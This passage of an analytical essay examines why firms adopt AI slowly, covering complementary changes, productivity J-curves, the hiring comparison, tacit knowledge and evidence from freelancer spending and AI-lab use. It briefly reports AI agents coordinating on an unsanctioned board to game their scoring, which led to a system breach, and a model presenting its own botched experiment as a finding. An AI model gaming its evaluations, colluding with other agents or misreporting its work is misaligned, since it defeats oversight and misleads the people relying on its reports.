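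Cost and interdependence are even harder to separate here than at AT&T. For an owner with a sound steam-powered mill, waiting until it wore out could easily be the most profitable choice. Electricity also became much cheaper over the period. But the old building was an obstacle only because its design suited the shaft. Without that interdependence, the owner could have bought motors one at a time as they became worth having. This is the history behind Narayanan's warning about "drop-in replacements" for workers.

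### Changes that pay only together

Economists call two changes complementary if making one increases the gain from making the other. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the idea in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990) to explain why factories that adopted flexible machinery also tended to change their stock levels, product range and working methods. A firm that copied only one of these changes might gain nothing.

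Feigenbaum and Gross build a simple model that shows how this happens. A firm carries out several activities, such as billing and customer service, and one central task, such as connecting calls, enters into all of them. Automating either the central task or the activity's own task reduces the cost of the activity by *α* ÷ 2. The firm also saves *β* if both are manual or both are automatic, because they then fit together. The cost of an activity is therefore

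*1 − (α ÷ 2 × number of its two tasks automated) − (β if the two match)*

Suppose *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.15, and multiply everything by $100 to make it easier to read.

| | Central task | Activity's own task | Cost of the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Manual | Manual | $85 |
| Change only the centre | Automatic | Manual | $90 |
| Change only the activity | Manual | Automatic | $90 |
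| Change both | Automatic | Automatic | $65 |

A manager who automates only the central task sees costs rise by $5 and may reasonably decide that the machine is no good. The same can happen to a manager who changes only the activity. If both act, the firm saves $20 before paying for the equipment. In the model, this problem arises whenever a good fit is worth more than automating one task (*β* > *α* ÷ 2).

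To get everyone to change together, somebody has to work out which changes are needed, persuade the people in charge of each part, and keep the business running during the transition. Even AT&T, with its powerful head office, had to win over regional managers who doubted the machine's reliability. The more tasks depend on the one a firm wants to automate, the harder the change is likely to be to coordinate. But some inventions need almost no complementary change. Feigenbaum and Gross mention vaccines and antibiotics, which spread rapidly, as well as hybrid corn.

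*Power and Prediction* (2022), by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, makes a similar distinction between uses of AI that fit into existing routines and uses that require those routines to change. Software that flags suspicious card payments can fit into a bank's existing routine, and banks adopted it quickly. In drug discovery, a better prediction is of limited use until the laboratory changes how it chooses and runs experiments, and adoption has been slower. We should therefore expect the same model to spread at very different speeds in different jobs, even if it is equally good at all of them.

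Complementarity also limits what a failed trial shows. A company that gives its staff an AI model, changes nothing else and sees no gain (the second row of the table) learns only that the model is unprofitable under the old arrangements. But defenders of any technology can abuse this point by always saying that the customer should have changed more. Their claim needs evidence from someone who made all the changes and gained by it. Manufacturers who designed new factories around electric motors provided that evidence.

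### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can lower a firm's measured productivity before raising it. Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million worth of goods a year. The firm buys a new system, and ten of them spend the next year redesigning jobs and retraining colleagues while the other ninety produce $9 million. Measured output per employee falls from $100,000 to $90,000. The year after, all 100 return to their usual work, and the new routines let them produce $11.5 million, or $115,000 each. On a graph, this dip and later rise look roughly like a J.

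In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that the dip is largely a measurement error. The ten employees were creating a valuable asset, a better way of working, but standard accounts record their wages as a cost and leave out the asset. If the accounts had valued the redesign at $1 million, they would have shown no fall in the first year. Later, the accounts overstate productivity growth because they ignore the asset that produced it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that counting such investments related to computers and software would have put American productivity about 16% above the official figure by the end of 2017.

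This may be one reason why so few of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw any effect of AI on productivity. But they would have given the same answer if AI were useless, so we can't tell from the flat part of a J-curve whether a rise will follow. Most firms don't seem to be making the investment that is supposed to cause the dip, judging by McKinsey's figures on redesigned workflows and the small AI budgets that Baslandze and colleagues found, so if there is a J-curve for AI, most firms have barely started on it.

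### From seed and switches to software

All three technologies are famous because they succeeded, which limits what we can learn from them about AI. Many other inventions spread slowly at first because they were no good and never caught on, and few historians write about them. Electricity's slow start shows that a technology can start slowly and still succeed, but not that a slow start makes success likely. Early versions of the successful technologies may also have been too poor to be worth using, as Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri (2014) argue for tractors. If so, part of the delay was the time it took to improve the technology, rather than slowness in adopting it.

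In these histories, low use of a technology was a fairly good guide to whether adopting it paid in a particular place at the time, but a poor guide to whether it worked. Corn farmers in 1932, owners of small telephone exchanges in 1930 and owners of sound steam-powered mills in 1900 mostly had good economic reasons to refuse technologies that could already do the basic job. This supports the premise that firms pursue profit but weakens the step from "firms are not using it" to "it can't do the work".

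AI should be able to avoid some of the old delays. A farmer had to wait a year for each result, whereas an office can try a model on fifty past claims in an afternoon. Small towns waited decades because AT&T had to install equipment in every exchange. A firm on Santa Catalina Island can now use the same online model as a bank in New York, at the same price per word. Firms can also get better models without rebuilding a factory. They still have to pay for integration, though, and small firms may have to wait for someone to sell them a ready-made product, much as southern farmers waited for a suitable hybrid.

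Unlike a seed or a switch, AI can also do part of the integration, as it did at KPMG. With today's models, AT&T in 1917 could have had AI draft the new directories, write instructions for customers and help to program a billing system, with people checking the results. People would still have had to approve the new prices and agree to the loss of the operators' jobs, and a sceptical regional manager would still have had to accept the risk of a failed exchange. AI is therefore likely to shorten the time spent on the work more than the time spent getting people to agree.

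## Why would AI be harder to take on than a new employee?

Companies take on people much faster than they take on machinery. A new accountant may be useful within weeks, and the company doesn't have to redesign its building first. People who expect capable AI to spread quickly argue that adopting it would be more like hiring an accountant than installing electric motors. If they are right, the history of motors and telephone exchanges is a poor guide to AI, and limited use today is strong evidence that the models lack something new employees have.

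### The comparison with hiring

Economists often expect AI to take decades to spread because earlier technologies did. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers that skilled immigrants enter an economy at once and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do the same. He defines AGI as AI that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company, carrying out research or learning a new skill. Unlike an engine, immigrants don't need someone else to find a use for them, because they look for openings, ask how things are done and learn whatever is missing.

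In the version he put to Amodei in February 2026, Patel goes further and argues that AI should be easier to take on than a person. A new employee needs months to learn how a company works, but an AI could read every message and document on the company's shared drive in minutes. Copies of the model could share whatever any one of them learned. Hiring people also involves a problem economists call adverse selection. Applicants know their own weaknesses better than the employer does, so the employer may end up with people whom others did not want. A company that has vetted one copy of a model can take on a thousand more and know what it is getting. Employers accept the difficulties of hiring and pay people more than $50 trillion in wages, so Patel concludes that slow diffusion can't explain why they don't use AI instead.

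These advantages depend on how many similar jobs a company has. Suppose it costs the insurance broker $10,000 to recruit and train a claims clerk, and one new clerk in five proves unsuitable. The broker then has to hire an average of 1.25 people for each suitable clerk, which costs $12,500. Connecting a model costs $100,000, but the same connection serves any number of copies. If the broker needs one clerk, AI costs eight times as much as a person. If it needs twenty, AI still costs $100,000, while people cost $250,000. AI is easiest to justify at large companies, but they also have the most lawyers and committees to review it.

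Patel could object to the $100,000. A new clerk logs in to the broker's existing software and reads the screen, and an AI as able as a clerk could do the same. Amodei partly agreed. He told Patel that deployment was being held back because models were not yet reliable enough at using a computer. As he recalled, scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. Firms therefore pay for some integration work because models lack this skill, and that part of the cost should fall as models improve.

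Byrnes was not describing the models of 2025, and wrote that a language model asked to found a company and run it for years would "crash and burn". In early 2026 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that language models would keep improving but would never match the human brain in some respects. He said they struggled most with work unlike anything in their training data. This view is harder to defend for mathematics, where AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, but it may still be true of running a company.

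Byrnes also gives a reason why AGI could exist without any firm using it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that a new kind of AI will go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years at most. Its developers might still be testing it at that point, and he adds that many people would take even longer to start using it. We couldn't then tell from low business use whether AGI existed in a laboratory, so the comparison with hiring can only help us judge AI that firms can buy.

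Skilled immigrants can't always start work in their field right away, either. A surgeon who moves from Manila to Chicago usually has to pass American examinations and repeat years of hospital training before operating. The surgeon is as able as before the move but lacks a licence, and a hospital that ignored this would be breaking the law. The comparison with immigrants works better for a programmer, who can show a client finished work and start the same week.

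### Fast but not instant

Amodei did not deny that AI has the advantages Patel listed, but replied that slow diffusion is real and does not come only from the models' limitations. Besides the legal, security and budget approvals he listed, leaders who know little about AI have to understand a product like Claude Code well enough to explain it to managers two levels below them. To make it work, someone at the company may then need to change the security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei said the model can do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to, and that takes time.

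He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. He described a fast curve for the models' capabilities, followed by another fast curve for the economy's use of them. His main evidence of speed was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year. He also said that many large companies were so impressed by Claude Code that they took shortcuts through their usual purchasing procedures, but that "a large enterprise that does food sales" still lagged well behind the start-ups. He thought even a "country of geniuses in a data center" would not be "an infinitely compelling product".

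Amodei accepts that no such country of geniuses exists yet, so he and Patel disagree only about how long a company would take to employ the geniuses if it could. A delay of many months is far shorter than AT&T's sixty years, but much longer than it takes to hire an accountant.

One reason for the difference is that the company has hired accountants before, so it already has a payroll system, a standard contract and a manager who knows what accountants do. Most of the steps on Amodei's list are things a company does once, when it takes on a new type of worker or supplier. A firm that hires its first employee in Brazil also needs lawyers, a new bank account and several meetings, however good the employee is. If this explanation is right, a company's second and third AI products should get through these steps much faster than its first.

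Rules written for weaker models can make the delay worse. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI at work, said in an interview published by Valence that some companies still follow policies from 2023 that ban AI unless a council approves the particular use. An employee with an idea waits five to seven months for a hearing, and the company may then buy a vendor's product instead. This wait is clearly friction, because it is the same whether the model is good or bad. Mollick also says that the most advanced users are often inside these organisations and keep quiet about what they have built. His account is based on conversations, not a survey, and Valence sells AI products to employers.

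### What firms already have for people

Patel's point about reading speed is also a good reason for a security review. A new clerk who gets access to the claims folder may also get access to a salary folder by mistake. The clerk will probably never open it, but an AI that reads the whole drive in minutes will, and it may use what it finds to answer a colleague's innocent question about staffing costs. Companies have long relied on people not having time to read everything, so before they give an AI access to the drive, somebody has to decide what each employee should be able to learn from the AI.

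Sharing between copies raises the same problem. Information about a planned merger must not pass from the copy that works for the legal department to the copy that drafts the staff newsletter. A law firm that acts for two companies suing each other keeps the two teams of lawyers apart, and it would have to do the same with the copies. This removes part of the advantage that Patel described.

Employment contracts and the law around them settle in advance who owns an employee's work, what the employee must keep secret and what happens if either side wants to end the arrangement. A firm's contract with an AI vendor, by contrast, usually treats the model as a software service and limits what the vendor owes if the model goes wrong.

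Someone also has to pay for mistakes. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, and insurers have long experience of how often accountants and drivers cause losses, but much less experience of AI agents. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company can therefore expect to be liable for its AI also, and its contract with the vendor may leave it to pay the whole cost.

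Methods of supervising employees are harder to apply to AI. A manager learns which clerk is careless and checks that clerk's work more closely, and the clerk has a reason to improve to keep the job. The manager can check a model's work too, but the model may produce as much in an hour as the whole office does in a week. If it makes a mistake on one file in fifty and handles 5,000 files, someone has to find 100 mistakes. The broker's $25,000 a year for checking and errors is a cost of this kind.

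Vetting a model once doesn't remove the risk of hiring it again. The next job may be different, and vendors regularly replace their models, so a company may have to repeat its tests. Copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose each of twenty clerks has a one-in-ten chance of misunderstanding a new rule about flood damage. On average two will get it wrong, and someone will probably notice that the clerks disagree. If twenty copies of a model have the same chance of error but behave identically, the average is still two, but one time in ten all twenty will get it wrong and nobody in the office will see a disagreement.

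Worse, the copies might cooperate in something the company does not want. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board while trying to game their scoring, which led to a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a sign of both agents' abilities and their risks. The incident counts against the view that models are bad at organised work. It also gives a security officer a sensible reason to refuse to use AI agents, and a more capable model would not necessarily change the officer's mind.

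### The work nobody wrote down

Mollick responds to the comparison with hiring by arguing that much of what makes firms work is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. The staff of an accounting firm may know that one client always sends its invoices late, or that the official form for new suppliers is out of date and everyone emails Maria instead. An AI can read every document in minutes, but it learns only what the documents contain. If they describe the official form, it will fill in that form instead of emailing Maria.

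Managers may not know how the work gets done. In *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage Can* (2025), Mollick recounts research by the sociologist Ruthanne Huising on teams of employees who mapped what people in their companies really did. The teams found work duplicated across departments, reports that nobody used and semi-official ways of getting things done. A company in that condition has no accurate instructions to give an AI. Mollick leaves open whether this will matter for long, because a company might be able to describe the result it wants and let an AI work out how to produce it, ignoring the old procedures.

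Barres and colleagues give an example in which the calculation is trivial but getting the information for it is hard. After a merger, a human resources employee has to work out the official service date for a group of staff. The answer may depend on the company handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, the benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some of the information is confidential. A deadline is approaching, so it matters whom the employee asks first.

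Replacing Patel's video editors with AI poses a similar problem, because they learn over several months what he and his audience like. In the interview, Patel asked when an AI could learn what an editor knows after six months in the job. Amodei replied that a country of geniuses could study the earlier episodes, the history of edits and viewers' reactions, and ask Patel and the staff questions. He guessed that this was one to three years away. Patel answered that models already did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but that he had no way to keep helping them improve, as he would with an employee.

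Amodei offered programming as a counterexample. He said that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints he heard about Claude Code. A new engineer might need six months to understand the code, but a model that can take in a million tokens at once can absorb in one session what would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel thought programming was unusual because the code serves as a memory outside the model, and he doubted that many other jobs have an equivalent.

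Patel seems right about the difference between the jobs. Code records in detail what a program does, because a computer can only run instructions that someone has written down. An edited episode shows which shots the editor kept, but not why they cut a joke or which guest's complaint led to a new habit. A firm could ask its editors to write down their reasons, but this would take time away from editing. People are also often bad at explaining their own judgement, as the Indonesian seaweed farmers were with the size of their pods.

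### Does the quality of management matter?

A 2026 study of British firms by Coyle and others links management practices to the use of AI. This suggests that conditions inside the firm matter as well as the models' limitations, which should affect firms that do the same work equally. One possible reason for the link is that good managers notice profitable tools sooner. Another is that well-run firms tend to keep records and write down procedures, which gives a model more information to use. For example, an AI could look for the cause of a recurring fault at a textile mill that kept a systematic record of defects, but it would have nothing to work with if only the foreman knew about the faults.

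But a link of this kind can't show that better management would lead to more use of AI. Well-managed firms may be larger, employ more graduates or do more of their work on computers, and any of these could make AI more useful to them. Some may also adopt it because ambitious managers want to be seen using new technology.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. It found that using AI in production reduced productivity and profits in the short run, like the dip at the start of a J-curve, and that older businesses lost the most. About a third of the losses at older plants came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster over time, but leaving out the ones that failed makes early adoption look better than it was.

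These results make a manager's caution look more reasonable. A long-established plant that expected AI to disrupt its routines and lower its profits for a few years was probably right. The results also show that a firm can lose something valuable when it changes how it works, even if the technology works. However, they concern industrial AI from before ChatGPT, and Byrnes or Patel could fairly reply that a system for monitoring machines is nothing like a new employee. Such a system cannot adapt to a plant, so the plant has to reorganise around it.

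### Friction or missing capability?

If a person could pick up the unwritten context of a job and a model cannot, the model lacks a capability. The definition of capability allows the AI reasonable set-up, which should mean what the firm would give a competent newcomer: a login, access to the files, introductions to colleagues, answers to questions and some patience with early mistakes. The firm would not have a team of engineers spend six months building special software around the newcomer.

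The AI should be compared with a new employee who works remotely, since neither can overhear conversations in the office. Many people have learned office jobs entirely through email, shared documents and video calls. Suppose a remote employee and an AI start at the broker on the same day, with the same access and the same amount of a manager's time. If the employee is doing the job well after three months and the AI is still repeating its first week's mistakes, the AI lacks a capability. If the AI would have done equally well but the broker never gave it a login, the obstacle is friction. If the AI does equally well only after the broker has paid for $100,000 of extra engineering, someone could reasonably call this insufficient return when explaining the broker's decision, or missing capability when describing the AI's ability.

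Patel's attempts to get useful work from models are a rough version of this test, and they suggest that the models lack the capability. Patel chose the tasks, had good reason to want the tools to work and needed nobody's approval. A strict test would also give the model as much coaching as a new editor gets over six months.

Such a model may lack what Barres and colleagues, writing in November 2026, call *organizational navigation capability*. They define this as an agent's ability to recognise how its actions fit into a firm's changing structure of other people's work, knowledge, authority and commitments, and to adapt to that structure. In the merger example, an AI that relies on the handbook and never realises that the consultant might know better lacks this capability. If the AI does ask, but gets no answer because the consultant's contract allows discussion only with named staff, it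 has run into friction.

They distinguish skill at navigating an organisation from proper conduct. An agent might be very good at finding out who knows what, yet use a confidential document it had no right to open or act on a correct recommendation without the required approval. A firm would be right to reject such an agent, and making it more skilled could make the problem worse. Proper conduct is part of the job, so an AI that cannot reliably keep information confidential is not yet capable of a job that requires it.

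Benchmark scores are weak evidence of either ability. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 118 (23%) claimed to include any of six organisational features, such as scattered information, the need for approval or colleagues with conflicting interests. Only 81 reported results for any feature separately. Only four placed the knowledge an agent needed in the heads of colleagues. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two tests built from real professional work, include none of the six features because the AI works alone with all the materials supplied.

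Coverage is improving. One of 49 benchmarks from before 2023 claimed an organisational feature, compared with 42 of 129 from 2026. The counts are approximate because a language model read the papers describing the benchmarks, not the test tasks themselves. Two of the four researchers also work for Mercor, a company with an interest in new kinds of AI evaluation. But rough numbers are enough to support their main point, that a model can do very well on today's best-known tests without having to work out whom to ask.

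Work is harder for a model when it depends on another person. One of the few tests that isolate this effect is τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Success fell substantially when the agent had to guide a user through some of the steps instead of acting alone. A human agent might also do worse with a confused customer, so the drop alone can't show that the model is worse than a new employee.

### Obstacles that a perfectly capable AI would still meet

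One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine an AI with no weaknesses. If it understood everything it read, noticed what was missing, asked the right person and never made a mistake, any remaining obstacle would lie outside the AI.

| Obstacle | Would perfect ability remove it? | What would still cause delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | Mostly, since the AI could use the same screens as the staff | Someone has to issue a login |
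| Unwritten knowledge | Mostly, since the AI would ask about what it did not know | Colleagues have to be willing to answer |
| Checking | Not at first | The firm does not yet know that the AI makes no mistakes |
| Confidential files | No | The firm has to decide what the AI may read and repeat |
| Budget approval | Partly, since the AI could write the proposal | A manager has to agree to it |
| Signatures and licences | No | Laws and professional rules require a person |
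| Staff who fear for their jobs | No | They may withhold help or advise against the AI |

Even if the AI were perfect, the firm would have to check its work for a long time before trusting it. Suppose the broker wants to be 95% confident that the AI makes a serious error in fewer than one claim in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* claims would be 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. At 50 claims a week, the broker would need to see 60 weeks of flawless work.

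The broker would be holding the AI to a higher standard than a person, since no employer asks a new clerk for 3,000 perfect files. The broker would have some reason to do this, because copies of the AI might soon be handling every claim. But it could also establish the AI's reliability much faster than a person's. It could give the AI 3,000 old claims with known answers, or rely on the results of other brokers that had used the same model. Patel's point about vetted copies is strong here, because one human clerk's good record is little evidence of how the next clerk will perform.

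Rules about who may make a decision would be a longer-lasting obstacle. Giving a routine dose of medicine is technically simple, as Barres and colleagues point out, but a nurse cannot do it until a physician has ordered the dose and a pharmacist has checked it. An AI that always knew the right dose would still have to wait for both of them. The hospital could ask regulators to change the rule, but the regulators would want evidence, and patients might object.

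Replacing the physician and the pharmacist with AI as well would not remove every coordination problem. Barres and colleagues expect a group of capable agents with different knowledge and authority to face many of the same difficulties as people, such as deciding who can overrule whom. They also think faster work could make some of these difficulties worse. If an AI drafts a contract in ten minutes instead of three days, the partner who has to approve it may receive twenty contracts in a morning.

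For ordinary office work, most of the remaining obstacles would probably delay a fully capable AI by months or perhaps a year or two, which is about what Amodei expects. Licensed work could take much longer. The comparison with hiring is therefore a poor guide to the first year after such an AI goes on sale, when lawyers are still reading the contract and managers are still testing it on old files. By the third or fourth year, it would be hard to blame paperwork if a firm still had not used the AI to fill an ordinary office job that it could do for much less than a salary.

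## What do the users with the fewest obstacles do?

At a large company, lawyers, security staff and budget committees can delay or block the use of a good AI product. A two-person shop has none of these, and a business that buys logos from freelancers can change supplier in an afternoon. If such obstacles are the main reason AI use is limited, these businesses should already have given AI much of their work. If the main reason is that the models can't do the work, these businesses should have tried AI and kept it only for the tasks it does well.

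In the Census figures, the smallest firms use AI less than large firms do, even though large firms have more committees. This seems to count against friction as the explanation for limited use. But small firms also have less work over which to spread the cost of set-up, so their return can be too low even with hardly any friction.

### A two-person shop

Joel Jensen tried to automate a two-person clothing shop with AI. It failed at customer service in early 2025 but succeeded on the third try, with newer models, and saved the shop hours of work. Ordering stock caused trouble, and Jensen's overall conclusion was mixed.

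Approval procedures can't explain the early failure, because a shop this small has none. The later success suggests the models had lacked the ability, although Jensen had presumably also learned from the first attempts how to set the system up better. An observer who inferred missing capability from the shop's low use of AI in early 2025 would have been right about customer service, but the conclusion would soon have been out of date.

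One difference between the two tasks is how serious a mistake can be. A shop can apologize for a clumsy reply to a customer, but a wrong order could leave it with sixty unsold winter coats in April. Even an AI that ordered stock fairly well might not be worth using if the owner had to check every order. This is only an anecdote about one shop, but the owner wanted the technology to work and kept trying.

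### Businesses that stopped hiring freelancers

Businesses that buy freelance work through websites such as Upwork and Fiverr can stop at any time without dismissing employees. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) examined whether these businesses had switched to AI, using records of card payments and bank transfers from thousands of firms between 2021 and 2025. The records came from Stevens's employer, Ramp, which handles other firms' spending. They show what firms paid for, so they test revealed preference more directly than a survey does.

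Freelance marketplaces received 0.66% of the firms' spending in late 2021 and 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share paid to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

These trends alone can't show that AI replaced the freelancers, since firms might have cut back for other reasons. Stevens therefore compared firms that had relied on freelancers to different degrees before ChatGPT appeared. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that heavy and light users would have followed parallel paths without AI, so any later gap between them is the effect of AI. The heaviest users had put at least three quarters of their recorded spending into the marketplaces. By late 2025, that share had fallen by 15 percentage points relative to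 the lightest users, and the share they spent on AI had risen by 0.8 points.

Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less they spent on freelancers. At that rate, a firm that cut $100,000 of freelance work would spend only $3,000 more on AI. In the next group, which had put between half and three quarters of its spending into marketplaces, the figure was $0.30, or $30,000 for the same cut. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

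The estimate is shaky. The heaviest users' spending on freelancers was already unusually high in late 2021, so the two groups' spending may not have been moving in parallel. Stevens also sorted firms by their spending in a single quarter. A start-up that hired freelancers to build its website that spring would count as a heavy user, and its spending would have dropped once the site was finished, with or without ChatGPT. Firms that put three quarters of their spending into marketplaces must also be rare, since the average was below 1%.

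The ratio also doesn't measure how much cheaper AI is at the same work. It leaves out the time employees now spend using a chatbot instead of sending the job to a freelancer, any engineers the firm hired to build its AI tools, and AI from Google and Microsoft, which Stevens could not identify reliably in the records. Some firms may also have had less of the work done.

Still, the study is good evidence that some buyers who faced few obstacles adopted AI quickly. It fits earlier research cited by Stevens, which found large falls in freelance job postings for writing, coding and image creation after ChatGPT's release. Demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills that complement AI, such as building chatbots, held steady or rose.

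### Whole projects

Firms were cutting their spending on freelancers while AI could complete very few freelance projects by itself. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. At the launch in October 2025, an agent called Manus came first with 2.5%, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*.

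These facts are compatible because few buyers need an agent to do a whole project. A marketing manager who used to pay a freelancer for product descriptions can write them with ChatGPT and correct the mistakes, but can't easily do the same for an animated advertisement. The spending records and the index suggest that buyers switched to the models where these were useful and kept paying people for other work. If the revealed-preference argument is right, firms should behave this way.

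AI has since become much better at whole projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November. Part of the increase up to July came from a better set-up, in which each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise its drafts. The testers also raised the spending limit for Fable 5 to $150 per project.

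A score of 15.8% may be of no use to a buyer even though 41.3% is valuable. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $100 and the buyer spends $50 worth of time inspecting the result. If the attempt fails, the buyer hires the freelancer after all. Trying AI first pays when

*chance of success × freelancer's price > cost of the attempt + cost of inspecting it*

Here the chance of success has to exceed 150 ÷ 600, or 25%.

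| Chance of success | Average cost of trying AI first | Cost of going straight to the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $735 | $600 |
| 15.8% | $655 | $600 |
| 41.3% | $502 | $600 |

At these made-up prices, a buyer who faced no obstacles would have ignored AI in July and tried it on every project in November. Adoption can therefore stay near zero while capability increases sixfold, then jump. Real buyers would adopt AI more gradually, because they can guess which projects suit it and start with those.

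The result also depends on how well the buyer can inspect the work. For one project, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A buyer who only glanced at the picture would have accepted the work, because the problem was visible only in the 3D file.

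AI is not yet good at this inspection. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but a buyer who relied on it would have paid for many projects that human judges rejected.

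Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. The agents still could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. We should therefore expect even the most willing buyers to adopt AI unevenly, and a buyer who first tried it on music transcription would get a poor impression of it.

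### Companies that build AI

AI companies should have the fewest obstacles. Their staff understand the models, can use them before anyone else and have an interest in making them look useful.

The users with the fewest obstacles use AI far more heavily than other firms do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices it charges customers. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day, and the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. The financial executives' survey implied an AI budget of about $300 per employee for all of 2026, so the median OpenAI researcher used eight times as much in a day as a typical firm planned to spend on AI per employee in a year.

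OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, so its researchers can afford uses that would be wasteful elsewhere. But they seem to value the agents highly. They said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are stated preferences, because nobody had to make the trade.

But people still do much of the research. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

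Google DeepMind reported in October that a human still steered or contributed to about 88% of its code changes. This may be because the models can't do the job alone, since one might expect a company with this much expertise to let them if they could. It may also reflect caution. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said the company would keep human oversight of AI that improves AI because of concerns about losing control (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). If a company requires a person to look at each change, its rate of human involvement will be high however good its models are.

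AI companies disagree about how much this use has achieved. The same October report from Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, but in late November Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the recent leap in its models' abilities. At Anthropic the effect seems to be large. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the company with unusually deep access and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most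 informative. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning.

By contrast, 89% of executives at ordinary firms saw no effect of AI on productivity over three years. Some of the difference must be due to friction and to AI companies using newer models. But their work also suits the models unusually well, because so much of it is programming that a computer can check. An insurance broker who removed every obstacle would not necessarily get the same results.

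### A research group that tried to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is a better comparison for an ordinary office. Its staff know the models as well as almost anyone outside the companies that make them, but they also design graphics, write reports and decide what to study next.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over some of his own work to AI, including rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters. According to *How close is AI to taking my job*, a task counted as complete only if Ho would want to use the result in practice, and AI failed every task.

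Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

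That does not mean the models could replace 65% of the staff. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Some requirements are also much easier than others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the failures as an important finding about what the models could do, which would have left a manager who trusted the report worse off than one with no report.

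Models improved again within weeks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in November, but that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. The 17-point gap between Fable and Astra also shows how much standard benchmarks leave out, since the two score about the same on Epoch's index of those benchmarks.

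The test is hard on the models because it requires publishable work on the first attempt, without asking questions. Few new employees would manage that, and Epoch would not dismiss them for failing. The models might have done better with feedback, though someone would have had to spend time giving it. There were also few tasks, all from one small organisation with high standards.

AI could do only one of the tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. Epoch, which has few obstacles to using AI, adopted it for charts soon after it was good enough and kept people on the other tasks. For an organisation like this, low use of AI is informative about what AI can do.

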